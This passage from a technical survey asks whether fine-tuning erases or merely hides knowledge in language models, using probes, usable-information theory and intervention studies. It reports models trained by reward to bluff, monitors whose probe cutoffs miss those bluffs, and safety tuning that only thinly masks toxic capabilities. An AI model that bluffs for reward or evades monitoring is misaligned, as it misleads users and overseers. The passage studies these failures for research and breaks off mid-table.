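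Rounding is therefore unlikely to erase the difference between two short factual questions, but a reader still has to do some work to use that difference. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) used their own method to reconstruct ten-token prompts from GPT-2's last layer. They recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly when the search was limited to 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidate tokens at each position. Raising those limits to 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates, with the same model, increased exact recovery to 97.5% and the time per token from 15.4 to 27.5 seconds.

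### The fact is in the weights

A reader can reconstruct the prompt perfectly without learning what the model knows. For example, the prompt "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" doesn't contain the answer. The model's answer depends on a fact stored in its weights.

Blackwell's framework obscures this because it assumes that the decision maker knows how probable each observation is in each state. If the states are "the claim is true" and "the claim is false", and the claim comes from a known collection, knowing these probabilities amounts to having a list of the hidden states that go with true claims. A reader with this list already knows which claims are true and needs the hidden state only to identify the claim in the prompt, so an untrained network would also work.

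One repair is to limit the reader, so that they can't use a list of answers or a copy of the base model. The other is to treat the weights as the signal and the fact (which city is the capital) as the state. If Australia had a different capital, the training text and therefore the weights would be different. Fine-tuning then processes that signal. If the fine-tuning data carry no information about the fact, the new weights are a garbling of the old ones in Blackwell's exact sense, and even an unlimited reader can't do better with them than with the old ones. But if the people who compare answers reward correct ones, the new weights may contain facts that the old ones lacked.

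Treating the weights as the signal makes sense because they store the knowledge, but it is hard to apply. Filling in Blackwell's table would require pre-training many models on text from imaginary worlds with different capitals. An unlimited reader is also too powerful. Nearly every gradient step is reversible, at least locally, so a reader who knew every detail of the fine-tuning might be able to run it backwards. Researchers who study weights therefore need to limit the reader too, for example by capping the amount of retraining or the length of the program used to restore a lost skill.

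### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined information relative to a limited reader. Let X be what the reader sees, such as a hidden state, and Y what they want to predict, such as whether a claim is true. V is the set of predictors they may use, for instance all linear probes. A predictor f looks at x and gives each possible y a probability, f[x](y). The uncertainty that remains for this reader is

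H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)],

and the usable information, also called V-information, is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

The expression in square brackets is a penalty for giving the correct answer a low probability. E is the average over cases, inf is the lowest average that the permitted predictors can reach or approach, and ∅ means predicting without seeing X. Usable information is therefore the amount by which seeing X lowers the reader's best average penalty. It is never negative, because Xu and colleagues require V to include the option of ignoring X. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

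Suppose that true and false claims are equally common. Without the hidden state, the best prediction is 50%, with an average penalty of 1 bit. If the best linear probe always assigns 90% probability to its answer and is right 90% of the time, the average penalty falls to 0.47 bits, so the hidden state contains 0.53 bits of information that a linear probe can use. If fine-tuning reduced both figures to 70%, only 0.12 bits would remain usable.

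Garbling never raises ordinary mutual information, a rule known as the data processing inequality. Usable information doesn't obey this rule, as Xu and colleagues illustrate with encryption. With unlimited computing power, anyone could decrypt an intercepted message, so the encrypted text has as much mutual information with the enemy's plans as the plain text does. But for a reader who can only analyse ordinary language, the encrypted text has about zero usable information. Decrypting it raises the usable information without adding any information about the plans, because decryption performs a computation that this reader couldn't.

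The same can happen inside a network. Suppose a hidden state has two entries, each randomly +1 or −1, and the claim is true if they match. No weighted sum of the entries is correlated with the truth, so a linear probe learns nothing from them. If the next layer multiplies them, the product is 1 for true claims and −1 for false ones, and a linear probe on that layer can tell the two apart perfectly. If fine-tuning removed the multiplication, a linear probe could no longer do this, but a reader who multiplied the entries still could.

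If a linear probe's score falls after fine-tuning, the information may still be in the hidden states, but in a form the probe can't read as well. Fine-tuning can also make a fact easier to read without adding to what the model knew. Whether hidden states are more informative than text also depends on the reader. A model's text is a garbling of its hidden states, but a person who reads English and has no probe will learn much more from the text than from a hidden state of 4,096 numbers.

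Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020) made a similar point about designing features for a classifier in *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*. A tangled set of features has the same mutual information with the labels as a set whose classes a straight line can separate, if each set can be converted into the other. They therefore defined features as sufficient for a given family of predictors if some predictor in that family can use them to reach the lowest loss the family could achieve with any features.

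Usable information is also easier to measure than mutual information, which is hard to estimate for long lists of numbers. Xu and colleagues proved an upper limit on the error in estimating usable information, and this limit depends on how complex the permitted predictors are. For linear predictors of bounded size, it shrinks with the square root of the number of labelled examples, so using four times as many examples halves it.

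The question about fine-tuning then becomes whether a linear probe, or some other reader that needs little compute, does worse with the fine-tuned model's hidden states than with the base model's. The right reader depends on the purpose. A company that checks every answer its model gives needs something fast, whereas someone trying to extract dangerous knowledge from downloaded weights may be willing to work for weeks. Fine-tuning could therefore stop the company's monitor from reading a fact that the attacker can still recover.

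Usable information is based on a single penalty for all readers, so, like AUROC, it can hide disagreements between decision makers. Someone with particular stakes should replace that penalty with their own losses.

A probe may also classify a claim using clues in its wording, without drawing on the model's knowledge. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, addressed this kind of problem by measuring only the usable information a hidden state adds to a baseline, such as the fixed vectors for the prompt's words. With this correction, they found that information about parts of speech remains accessible at deeper layers than researchers had thought.

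Researchers can limit the reader's data instead of the predictors. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) proposes a measure that does this and also violates the data processing inequality. The measure would fall if a probe needed far more labelled examples after fine-tuning than before. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) introduces a measure of all the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. This measure is less useful here because it doesn't depend on whether the structure is relevant to any particular task.

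### What ideal preference fine-tuning does to the answers

A language model uses its hidden states to compute probabilities for its possible answers, and its text is chosen from these probabilities. When preference fine-tuning includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, an exact formula gives the probabilities that would maximize the training objective.

Let π_ref(y|x) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, π(y|x) the same for the model in training, r(x,y) the reward, and β the strength of the penalty. For each prompt, training tries to maximize

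Σ_y π(y|x) r(x,y) − β Σ_y π(y|x) log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. Now define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for the reward gives r(x,y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x). Putting that into the first expression turns it into

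β log Z(x) − β Σ_y π(y|x) log[π(y|x) / π*(y|x)].

The first term doesn't depend on π. The remaining sum is the KL divergence from π*, so the whole expression is highest when π equals π*.

Rafailov and colleagues built DPO on this formula. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets it as an update of beliefs, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The ideal model reweights the starting model's answers and doesn't replace them with new ones. For any two answers,

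π*(y₁|x) / π*(y₂|x) = [π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)] · exp([r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)]/β).

A reader who knows β and the difference in reward can divide by the last factor to recover the starting model's odds. They don't need Z(x), which cancels out.

Suppose two prompts each have one true answer and one flattering false answer. The starting model is fairly sure of the truth on the first prompt and less sure on the second. The reward favours flattery enough to divide the odds of the true answer by 36, which takes a reward gap of 0.36 if β is 0.1.

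| | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true answer before | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Odds before | 9 | 1.5 |
| Odds after | 0.25 | 0.042 |
| Probability of the true answer after | 0.20 | 0.04 |

In both cases the model now usually gives the false answer. But a reader who sees the probabilities can multiply the odds by 36 to recover the original 0.90 and 0.60, so no information is lost.

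One sampled answer is much less helpful. A reader who knows all four probabilities and sees a single answer would pick the right one of two equally likely cases 65% of the time before fine-tuning and 58% afterwards, compared with 50% by guessing. With twenty sampled answers from the fine-tuned model, they would be right about seven times out of eight.

The inversion fails completely if the reward gap is infinite or β shrinks to zero, because the probability of the true answer then becomes zero. Small values of β also make it fail in practice. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), a study of why preference fine-tuning makes answers less varied, reports that β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1. If 80% of people prefer one of two answers and the starting model rates them equally, the ideal model gives the preferred answer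 99.9999% of the time at β = 0.1. At β = 0.01 the odds are about 10^60 to 1, so the other answer will never appear in a sample in practice.

A small β also magnifies any error in the reader's estimate of the reward. If the estimated reward gap is off by 0.05, the recovered odds are off by a factor of 1.6 at β = 0.1 and 148 at β = 0.01. Even a perfect inversion recovers only the starting model, which developers have usually already fine-tuned on examples of good answers, so it can't undo the effects of that earlier stage.

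Real training only approximates the ideal. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) tested how often preference-tuned models give a higher probability to the answer that people preferred. Most leading models did so less than 60% of the time on common datasets, well below what perfect optimization would achieve. The study attributes this to the DPO objective, which has trouble correcting even mild ranking errors in the starting model. Applying the inversion formula to such a model would give the wrong probabilities.

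The formula therefore supports the modest conclusion that the goal of preference fine-tuning doesn't require a model to lose information. The formula doesn't constrain the hidden states or the weights, since very different networks can give the same answers with the same probabilities.

### Proving survival and proving loss

A fact survives fine-tuning for a class of readers if any reader in that class can still extract it, so showing that the fact is lost requires showing that every reader in the class fails. This follows from the definition of usable information, which uses the best predictor in V. The score of any particular predictor is therefore only a lower bound on the usable information.

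Pimentel and colleagues used the same reasoning about mutual information to argue that researchers should always choose the most accurate probe, however complex. Others prefer simple probes because a complex one might learn the task from its labelled examples instead of finding the answer in the hidden states. Pimentel and colleagues replied that there is no difference between the two in information theory. This is right for mutual information, but it doesn't help establish what a model knows, because a second language model, used as the reader, could reconstruct a claim from the hidden state and then use its own knowledge to judge whether the claim is true.

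When a reader recovers a fact from the hidden states, the result is convincing only if the reader couldn't have supplied the fact itself. As with any probe, researchers can test the reader on facts left out of its training. They can also give it hidden states from a network with random weights. If it does just as well with those, its success isn't evidence that the fine-tuned model retained anything.

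Loss is easiest to establish for linear probes. Fitting one is a convex problem, so a fitting program can't get stuck on a second-best solution. With enough examples, the sampling error is also small. But the finding holds only for linear readers of the hidden states tested. In the example with two entries, every linear probe fails even though the hidden state determines the answer.

If the class of readers is larger, such as all neural networks of a certain size, nobody can try every reader or be sure of finding the best one. The evidence that a fact was lost then consists of failed attempts to recover it. Those failures are stronger evidence if the same methods recover the fact from a model known to hold it.

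## Probes fitted before and after fine-tuning

Researchers can use two kinds of probe to compare a model before and after fine-tuning. They fit a frozen probe to the original model's hidden states, then apply it unchanged to the fine-tuned model's. They train a refit probe from scratch on the fine-tuned model's hidden states.

A linear probe refit on the fine-tuned model measures how much usable information a linear probe can extract from it. A frozen probe, fitted on the original model, tests whether the same probe still works after fine-tuning. If it does, the information has survived, but if it fails, the information may be gone or may only be represented differently.

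Suppose a model's hidden states have just two entries. The original model computes (1, 0) for every true statement and (−1, 0) for every false one, and half of the statements are true. The frozen probe uses the first entry as its score and calls a statement true if the score is above 0. Fine-tuning could then have any of these effects:

| Hidden states after fine-tuning (true; false) | Frozen AUROC | Frozen accuracy | Refit accuracy |
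|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged: (1, 0); (−1, 0) | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Shifted: (3, 0); (1, 0) | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| Reversed: (−1, 0); (1, 0) | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Rotated: (0, 1); (0, −1) | 0.5 | 50% | 100% |
| Erased: (0, 0); (0, 0) | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |

Only erasure removes information. The refit probe detects erasure but gives the same result in all the other cases, so it would miss changes that break an existing monitor. The frozen probe detects those changes but doesn't distinguish a rotation from an erasure.

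A refit probe can also succeed without detecting the old information. If fine-tuning teaches a model to refuse questions about one topic, a new probe may distinguish those questions by detecting that the model is about to refuse. A frozen probe was fitted before fine-tuning and can't have learned to do that, so its success is better evidence that the old information survived.

### True and false statements

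Du and colleagues used both kinds of probe on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They compared each base model with its "instruct" version, which has had all of the developer's fine-tuning, and with a version that had only supervised fine-tuning. Their test statements were short and unambiguous, such as "The otter is a mammal", and covered six topics, with 164 to 1,496 statements on each.

To build a probe, they averaged the hidden states at the last word of true statements, subtracted the same average for false statements, and used the difference as the weights. This difference is a direction that points from false to true. For each of the six topics, they fitted a probe to the other five and tested it on that topic. The table gives the probes' accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B in percent.

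| Topic left out | Base model, own probe | Instruct model, refit probe | Instruct model, frozen probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 81.1 | 94.7 | 95.9 |
| Spanish words | 97.2 | 95.2 | 98.9 |
| Inventors' home countries | 92.7 | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| Classes of animals | 97.2 | 98.8 | 96.5 |
| Symbols of elements | 92.0 | 96.2 | 95.1 |
| Scientific facts | 77.1 | 82.5 | 80.9 |

The frozen probe's accuracy was within 3.8 points of the refit probe's on all six topics, and higher on three. The frozen probe can do better because neither probe was trained on the topic being tested, and its direction may generalize better to that topic. On four topics, the frozen probe was more accurate on the instruct model than on the base model it was fitted to. The results for Mistral's instruct model were similar, with the frozen probe between 0.2 points worse and 4.7 points better than the refit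 one.

Du and colleagues left the Mistral model with only supervised fine-tuning out of this comparison because it did no better than guessing. A model that fails the test is where one would look for lost knowledge, so the omission matters. But the same model did well on nearly all the statements in another experiment, where the prompt included four worked examples, so it probably still had the knowledge.

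In that other experiment, Du and colleagues tried to find where the models store facts. They ran a model on a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced one hidden state with the corresponding one from "The city of Paris is in France". They then measured how far the model's output moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". They repeated this for every layer and word position to map where the replacement affected the output. The important positions were the subject, the object and the last word of the prompt.

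The maps of the base and instruct models had correlations above 0.98 on every set of statements, including those drawn from fine-tuning data. A few correlations were slightly lower for the versions with only supervised fine-tuning. One was about −0.08, for negated statements about Spanish words, where the Mistral model tended towards "TRUE" even when the statement was false.

These correlations somewhat overstate the similarity. Before computing them, Du and colleagues set every value in the lower half of the range to zero, which hides differences between the less important positions. Even so, some positions differed between the base and instruct models by half the scale.

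Hidden states from the base model nearly always worked when moved into the fine-tuned model, but the reverse often failed. Fine-tuning therefore seems to create new representations that the base model can't use, while leaving the fine-tuned model able to use the old ones. The failed transfers aren't evidence of lost information, because a hidden state can contain information that the base model can't use.

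Du and colleagues computed a refusal direction in the same way, from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, but the base model's direction had little in common with those of the fine-tuned models. The Llama instruct model refused 98% of harmful test requests. Removing its own refusal direction from its hidden states cut this to 1%, while removing the base model's direction only cut it to 95%. Adding its own direction made the instruct model refuse 100% of harmless requests, compared with 8% when the base model's direction was added.

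The contrast makes the result for truth more convincing because it shows that these methods can detect a change when there is one. However, safety fine-tuning does not train a model to misstate facts about otters or chemical elements. Tests on such statements can show whether fine-tuning does accidental damage, but not what happens to facts that it trains a model to avoid or deny.

### Questions without an answer

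Some fine-tuning makes a model stop saying "I don't know". Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, produced this effect with training that was not safety fine-tuning. They took Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already learned to admit ignorance, and fine-tuned it on HotpotQA, a set of trivia questions.

Shi and colleagues then fitted probes to tell answerable from unanswerable questions in FalseQA, a benchmark of questions with false premises. Probes refitted to the fine-tuned model had a high AUROC at every layer. Frozen probes, fitted to the model before it was trained on HotpotQA, also kept a high AUROC. They concluded that the model could still recognise the limits of its knowledge but could no longer express this.

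They also tried to restore the lost behaviour by training the model on examples of honest answers. About 60 gradient steps brought much of it back, which they took as a sign that the underlying ability was intact. But their final figures for this kind of retraining suggest that the model mostly learned to refuse. On questions about things that don't exist, retraining raised the F1 score (which combines how many unanswerable questions a model catches with how often it is right to refuse) from 35 to 68, but the difference between the refusal rates for unanswerable and answerable questions shrank from 14 to 9 percentage points. If the two kinds of question are equally common, these figures imply that the retrained model refused about 98% of the unanswerable questions and 89% of the answerable ones.

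Shi and colleagues' own method is more selective. It works in four steps:

1. Measure how strongly each neuron affects honest answers, and how strongly it affects the trivia task.
2. Select neurons that matter much more for honesty than for the task, in the layers where fine-tuning changed them most.
3. Reset their weights to the values they had before fine-tuning.
4. Adjust the reset weights slightly so that they work with the neurons left alone.

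The method raised F1 to 72 on the same questions about non-existent things and widened the difference in refusal rates to 36 points, while accuracy on the trivia task hardly changed (from 30.7% to 30.3%). Across all the models and tasks tested, it recovered about a third of the lost honesty.

This repair is useful in practice but is weak evidence of what the fine-tuned model had retained. Resetting weights to their old values brings information back from the original model, so it could work even if fine-tuning had erased that information. The frozen probes are better evidence, but they may have detected the odd wording of questions with false premises, a signal that would survive fine-tuning whether or not the model still recognised that it couldn't answer.

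### Models that bluff

*Honesty Is a Race* gives the most detailed comparison of frozen and refit probes. The researchers used reinforcement learning to make a three-billion-parameter Qwen model bluff on a logic puzzle, which lists facts and rules and asks whether a goal follows from them. A model can support "derivable" with a proof, and "underivable" with a list of everything that does follow.

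The model received a fixed reward for answering "derivable", even without a valid proof, so it could always get this reward by bluffing on a puzzle whose goal didn't follow. The honest answer could bring a larger reward, but the model risked getting nothing. In some runs this larger reward was given only if the list was correct, and in others it was given at random, with the same average frequency at the start. When the expected reward for honesty was too low, training led the model to call practically every puzzle derivable.

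This happened in ten of the runs that started from the same model. The resulting models recognised between 0% and 1% of the underivable puzzles, so their verdicts carried almost no information.

Before the reinforcement learning, the researchers fitted a probe to the starting model's hidden states at the last word of the prompt to distinguish derivable puzzles from underivable ones. It was 99% accurate on new puzzles. Applied to the ten bluffing models without refitting, the probe still separated the two kinds of puzzle with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99. At its original cutoff, however, it classified 55% to 98% of the underivable puzzles as derivable, much as the models did.

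The probe classified puzzles that scored above 0 as derivable. In models that stayed honest, the average scores for underivable puzzles were between −18 and −9. In the bluffing models, they were between +2 and +13, on the wrong side of the cutoff, but derivable puzzles scored higher still, with averages between +22 and +27. Raising the cutoff to a point between the two groups would again separate most of the puzzles correctly.

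A shift like this is a relabelling, not a garbling. If fine-tuning added 20 to every score, anyone who knew this could subtract 20 and recover the old scores. Any change that keeps the scores in the same order without merging any of them can be undone in the same way by someone who knows what it was. A garbling that lost information would have mixed the groups together, so that no cutoff could separate them as well as before.

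The change wasn't a perfect relabelling. At an AUROC of 0.92, the frozen probe ranks a derivable and an underivable puzzle in the wrong order about 8% of the time, which almost never happened in the models that stayed honest. Its direction had therefore lost a little information in some runs. Refit probes were still between 97.5% and 98.8% accurate on the bluffing models, so other directions made up for nearly all of the loss.

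The difference between the ranking and the cutoff matters for monitoring. With the old cutoff, a monitor that raised an alarm whenever the model said "derivable" and the probe disagreed would have missed most of the bluffs. Fixing it would take only enough labelled puzzles from the fine-tuned model to choose a new cutoff, which is a single number.

The probe could not have told derivable puzzles from underivable ones by their facts, number of rules or length, because the researchers made each underivable puzzle by changing a single element of one rule in a derivable one, which kept all three the same. On harder puzzles, where the probe was only 90% accurate to begin with, the frozen probe's AUROC in six bluffing models was between 0.90 and 0.95.

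But the prompt contains everything needed to solve a puzzle, so this tests reasoning rather than memory. The reward also came from a program instead of human preferences, and it did not depend on the probe. Training that uses probe scores can have other effects.

### Six kinds of preference fine-tuning

Sinha and colleagues studied preference fine-tuning directly, using only refit probes. Besides DPO, they tested PPO (the usual algorithm for RLHF), GRPO (which scores several answers to a prompt against each other), KTO (which needs only a good or bad mark for each answer), and SimPO and ORPO (which, unlike DPO, don't compare the model with its starting version). They applied each method to three models that had already had some fine-tuning. Their probes compared the hidden states at the end of two answers to the same prompt and predicted which answer people or other judges had preferred.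 The table gives the AUROC at each model's best layer.

| Method | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.851 | 0.906 | 0.938 |
| PPO | 0.852 | 0.907 | 0.938 |
| SimPO | 0.852 | 0.907 | 0.938 |
| DPO | 0.853 | 0.876 | 0.908 |
| ORPO | 0.855 | 0.860 | 0.912 |
| GRPO | 0.904 | 0.959 | 0.967 |
| KTO | 0.971 | 0.980 | 0.988 |

PPO and SimPO barely changed how well a linear probe could read preferences. DPO and ORPO made preferences slightly harder to read in two of the three models, while GRPO and KTO made them easier to read in all three. Preference fine-tuning therefore has no single effect on what a linear probe can extract, even when the goal is the same.

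The comparison between methods isn't entirely fair, though. KTO used its own version of the preference data, and each method's probes were tested on pairs from the version that method used. ORPO's learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was ten times DPO's. DPO and SimPO give the cleanest comparison because they had the same data and learning rate. In Llama, DPO lowered the AUROC by 0.03 and SimPO didn't change it. GRPO and PPO also shared a dataset, so the data alone can't explain why only GRPO improved the AUROC.

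Sinha and colleagues attribute the decline under DPO to a rotation of the features that the original and fine-tuned models share. This explanation works only if some features rotated relative to others, making the preference signal harder to separate from everything else. A rotation of the whole space can't be the cause, because a refit probe would rotate with it.

After ORPO fine-tuning, Llama's average score for conversational answers fell from 6.33 to 2.12 out of 10, but the AUROC of the probe on its hidden states fell only from 0.906 to 0.860. So a model whose answers have become very poor can still represent which of two answers is better.

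### When the direction turns

Fine-tuning sometimes shifts the truth direction. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) compared models that had learned to play characters with outdated beliefs, such as Charles Darwin, with models that showed emergent misalignment. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general.

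In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, emergent misalignment rotated the truth direction by roughly 55 degrees, leaving a cosine similarity of about 0.58 between the old and new directions. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would be nearly perpendicular, with a similarity close to 0, so the new direction still partly matched the old one.

How such a turn affects a frozen probe depends on how the other variation in the hidden states is spread across directions. If that variation is equally large in every direction, and a refit probe has an AUROC of 0.99, a frozen probe at this angle would have an AUROC of about 0.91. It would look as though fine-tuning had destroyed some information, even though a linear probe could still read all of it.

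Sturgeon and colleagues therefore fitted a new probe to each fine-tuned model and rescaled its scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. This removes the effects of rotation and shifting. They then measured how far the scores of particular false statements had moved towards 1.

Supervised fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers per persona moved the character's false beliefs by only 0.05, although the model played the persona convincingly. More thorough character training, which included DPO, moved them by 0.12. After emergent misalignment, false statements that denied historical atrocities or praised the people responsible moved by 0.28. Frozen probes showed an equal or larger shift for emergent misalignment, so refitting the probes didn't cause that shift.

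The models' behaviour only partly followed the same order. When challenged about a false claim, the 70-billion-parameter model defended it 14% of the time after the supervised training, 62% after the character training and 56% with emergent misalignment.

Du and colleagues' neutral statements couldn't have revealed this kind of change, because a probe may separate true from false statements about cities as well as before even when the model's assessment of a few sensitive claims has changed. However, the shift of 0.28 is an average, and it still leaves those claims closer to "false" than to "true". It doesn't show that a reader could no longer tell the true claims on that subject from the false ones.

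### What a truth probe measures

All of this assumes that truth probes detect truth. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes might instead track how coherent a statement is or how likely it is to appear in text. True statements are often the more likely ones, since people write "Paris is in France" far more often than "Paris is in Italy". Negated statements help distinguish truth from likelihood, because "Paris is not in Italy" is true but unusual to write. Du and colleagues used negated statements to map where facts are stored, but none of the six topics in their main probe comparison consisted of such statements. Their frozen probe may therefore have detected familiar combinations of words. In that case, its success would still show that the fine-tuned model represents which statements are likely, but not that it represents which are true.

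A probe may also respond to what the model believes at that moment, even if the belief is wrong. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) collected wrong answers that a model could recognise as wrong if asked separately. For example, a model might name Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City, yet give a different birthplace when asked where Clinton was born. Yang and Jia fitted a truth probe to 2,400 answers from other question sets and applied it just after the model gave its answer.

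The probe was poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, but much better at predicting whether the model would later retract an answer. Models retracted at most 26% of their wrong answers. Pushing the hidden state towards "incorrect" made them retract more than 70% of their answers, and pushing it towards "correct" reduced retractions to almost none, so the link between the hidden state and retraction was causal.

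Yang and Jia concluded that the probe measures a model's momentary belief, which can contradict the knowledge in its weights. They also found that fine-tuning models to retract their mistakes brought this belief closer to the facts. So if a truth probe does worse after fine-tuning, the model's momentary belief may have changed even though its weights still hold the fact and it would give that fact in answer to another question.

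### Fingerprints and paraphrases

Near-perfect scores can be misleading too. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two versions of each of five models, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. A linear probe told the two versions' hidden states apart with an AUROC above 0.999. In the original models, probes separated the correct answers from the wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.72 to 0.84.

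Zolfaghari also fine-tuned two more versions of each model on random data unrelated to honesty, and a probe could tell those apart almost as well, with an AUROC of at least 0.99 from the first layer on. Fine-tuning leaves detectable traces, so a probe that compares two fine-tuned models can succeed just by distinguishing one model from the other. The earlier result therefore doesn't establish that the probe found a dishonesty direction.

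Zolfaghari argued that the fingerprint and the honesty signal are largely separate, because their directions had a cosine similarity below 0.05. This is weak evidence, because each pair of models would probably have its own fingerprint, and two unrelated fingerprints would also be nearly perpendicular. The honesty direction could therefore be a fingerprint of the pair that produced it.

This problem is much less serious for comparisons of frozen and refit probes, because the positive and negative cases come from the same model. A fingerprint that is the same for every prompt shifts all the scores by the same amount, which could make the cutoff wrong but would not change the AUROC.

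Paraphrasing poses a more general problem. When Zolfaghari reworded the questions by replacing words, rearranging sentences or translating the text into another language and back, the AUROC of the same direction fell to between 0.52 and 0.59. Zolfaghari concluded that the direction depended on the wording of the questions. That can't be the whole explanation, because the probe also worked on exam questions from seven other subjects, with an AUROC of at least 0.91. A fingerprint would explain why the probe worked on new subjects, but not why it failed on paraphrases. Either way, the direction doesn't look like a general representation of honesty.

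Zolfaghari's other controls checked for simpler errors. Probes fitted to shuffled labels and probes that used only answer length both scored 0.50. Keeping all versions of each question together, in either the fitting set or the test set, lowered the AUROC by at most 0.02. Adding the direction to a model's hidden states had no reliable effect on its honesty and often reduced its answers to repeated fragments.

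The studies of frozen and refit probes used some but not all of these safeguards. Du and colleagues tested their probes on new topics with different sentence patterns, and showed that the truth direction affects the model's verdicts. *Honesty Is a Race* used new puzzles and closely matched pairs. Sinha and colleagues tested on held-out pairs of answers to the same prompt, but better answers may also differ from worse ones in length or style. Shi and colleagues relied mainly on transferring probes from the original model.

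Neither Du and colleagues nor *Honesty Is a Race* tested paraphrases, so their probes might depend on particular wording. Du and colleagues' variety of topics reduces this risk somewhat. The logic puzzles all have the same format, so the frozen probe might not work on the same rules written in ordinary English.

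## Changing hidden states to see what the model still uses

Even a probe that passes every check shows only that someone can read a property from the hidden states, not that the model uses it. Suppose that one entry of a hidden state is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and that the later layers multiply this entry by 2 to compute a verdict. If fine-tuning changes the 2 to 0, the probe will work as well as before, but the verdict will no longer depend on that entry. In Blackwell's terms, fine-tuning has left the signal unchanged but altered the matrix λ that turns it into text. Li, Zheng and colleagues saw something close to this in their small networks, where knowledge stayed readable after supervised fine-tuning but lost most of its influence on decisions.

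Researchers test whether a model uses a property by changing the model's hidden states and observing its output. In activation patching, they copy a hidden state from one run into another, or from one model into another, as Du and colleagues did with base and instruct models. In steering, they add a chosen vector to the hidden state, and in ablation they remove a component's contribution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends combining such tests. The evidence that a model uses the property is strong if patching restores a behaviour, ablation destroys it, and both effects hold on new prompts.

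### Toxic text after DPO

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, gave an early account of what DPO does inside a model. They studied GPT-2 medium, an early OpenAI model with 355 million weights. Much of each layer consists of neurons. Each neuron compares the hidden state with a stored vector, its key. The better the match, the more of a second stored vector, its value, the neuron adds to the hidden state.

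Lee and colleagues trained a probe to detect toxic comments, then found the 128 neurons whose value vectors were closest to the probe's direction. Many of these vectors made insults and swear words more probable. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic answers, subtracting one of the vectors from the last layer's hidden states cut the toxicity score of the model's text from 0.453 to 0.305.

DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations lowered the score to 0.208. The weights hardly changed, including those of the toxic neurons, whose cosine similarity to the originals stayed above 0.99. But these neurons became less active, because tiny changes spread over many earlier neurons added up to an offset that moved the hidden state away from the toxic neurons' keys. Lee and colleagues then multiplied the keys of seven toxic neurons by ten to make the neurons respond more strongly. The score rose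 to 0.458, so the toxic values still worked, and the later layers could still turn them into toxic text. The close match with the original 0.453 means little, because the size of the effect depends on how many neurons one scales and by how much.

Lee also worked on a follow-up that revised this account, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024). The team reasoned that if DPO worked mainly by quietening toxic neurons, quietening them in the original model should have much the same effect. They set that model's 256 most toxic neurons to their average activity after DPO. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B.

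The rest of DPO's reduction in toxicity came from small shifts across all the neurons. Slightly more than half of them came to contribute less to toxicity, and the others contributed more. Yang and colleagues then left the original weights alone and changed the activity of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, in whichever direction lowered toxicity. This reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO did in all four models, but slightly lowered language quality.

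*D-STEER* (Raina et al., 2025) describes DPO's effect as concentrated in a narrow set of directions. This is compatible with the follow-up, because thousands of neurons that each change slightly can together push the hidden state in one direction.

The later work therefore changed the explanation but confirmed that DPO barely alters the weights. Yang and colleagues conclude that harmful capabilities are "merely thinly masked". That seems right for toxic language, but the finding is weaker evidence about facts. Changes that small halved the toxicity score, so they might also disrupt a fact that the model stores weakly. Swear words are also common in pre-training text, and a model could keep them while losing something rarer.

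The result depends on the training objective too. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) also found that DPO made only small, diffuse changes inside the model. When they instead trained models to make the hidden states of toxic and harmless text indistinguishable, the changes were larger and concentrated in the later layers, at the toxic words.

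### A partisan signal in Llama

*The Neutral Mask*, by the political scientist Wendy Tam, uses intervention to study political content. Tam started from a probe that predicts a politician's party from the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The probe was fitted at layer 18 of 32 to 190,491 tweets by members of Congress and had an AUROC of 0.935. Positive scores indicate Republican.

Tam then gave the base and Instruct models 84 unfinished political sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be", along with nonpolitical ones on topics like cooking steak. Tam scored both models' hidden states with the same probe.

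| Probe score over 84 prompts | Base model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
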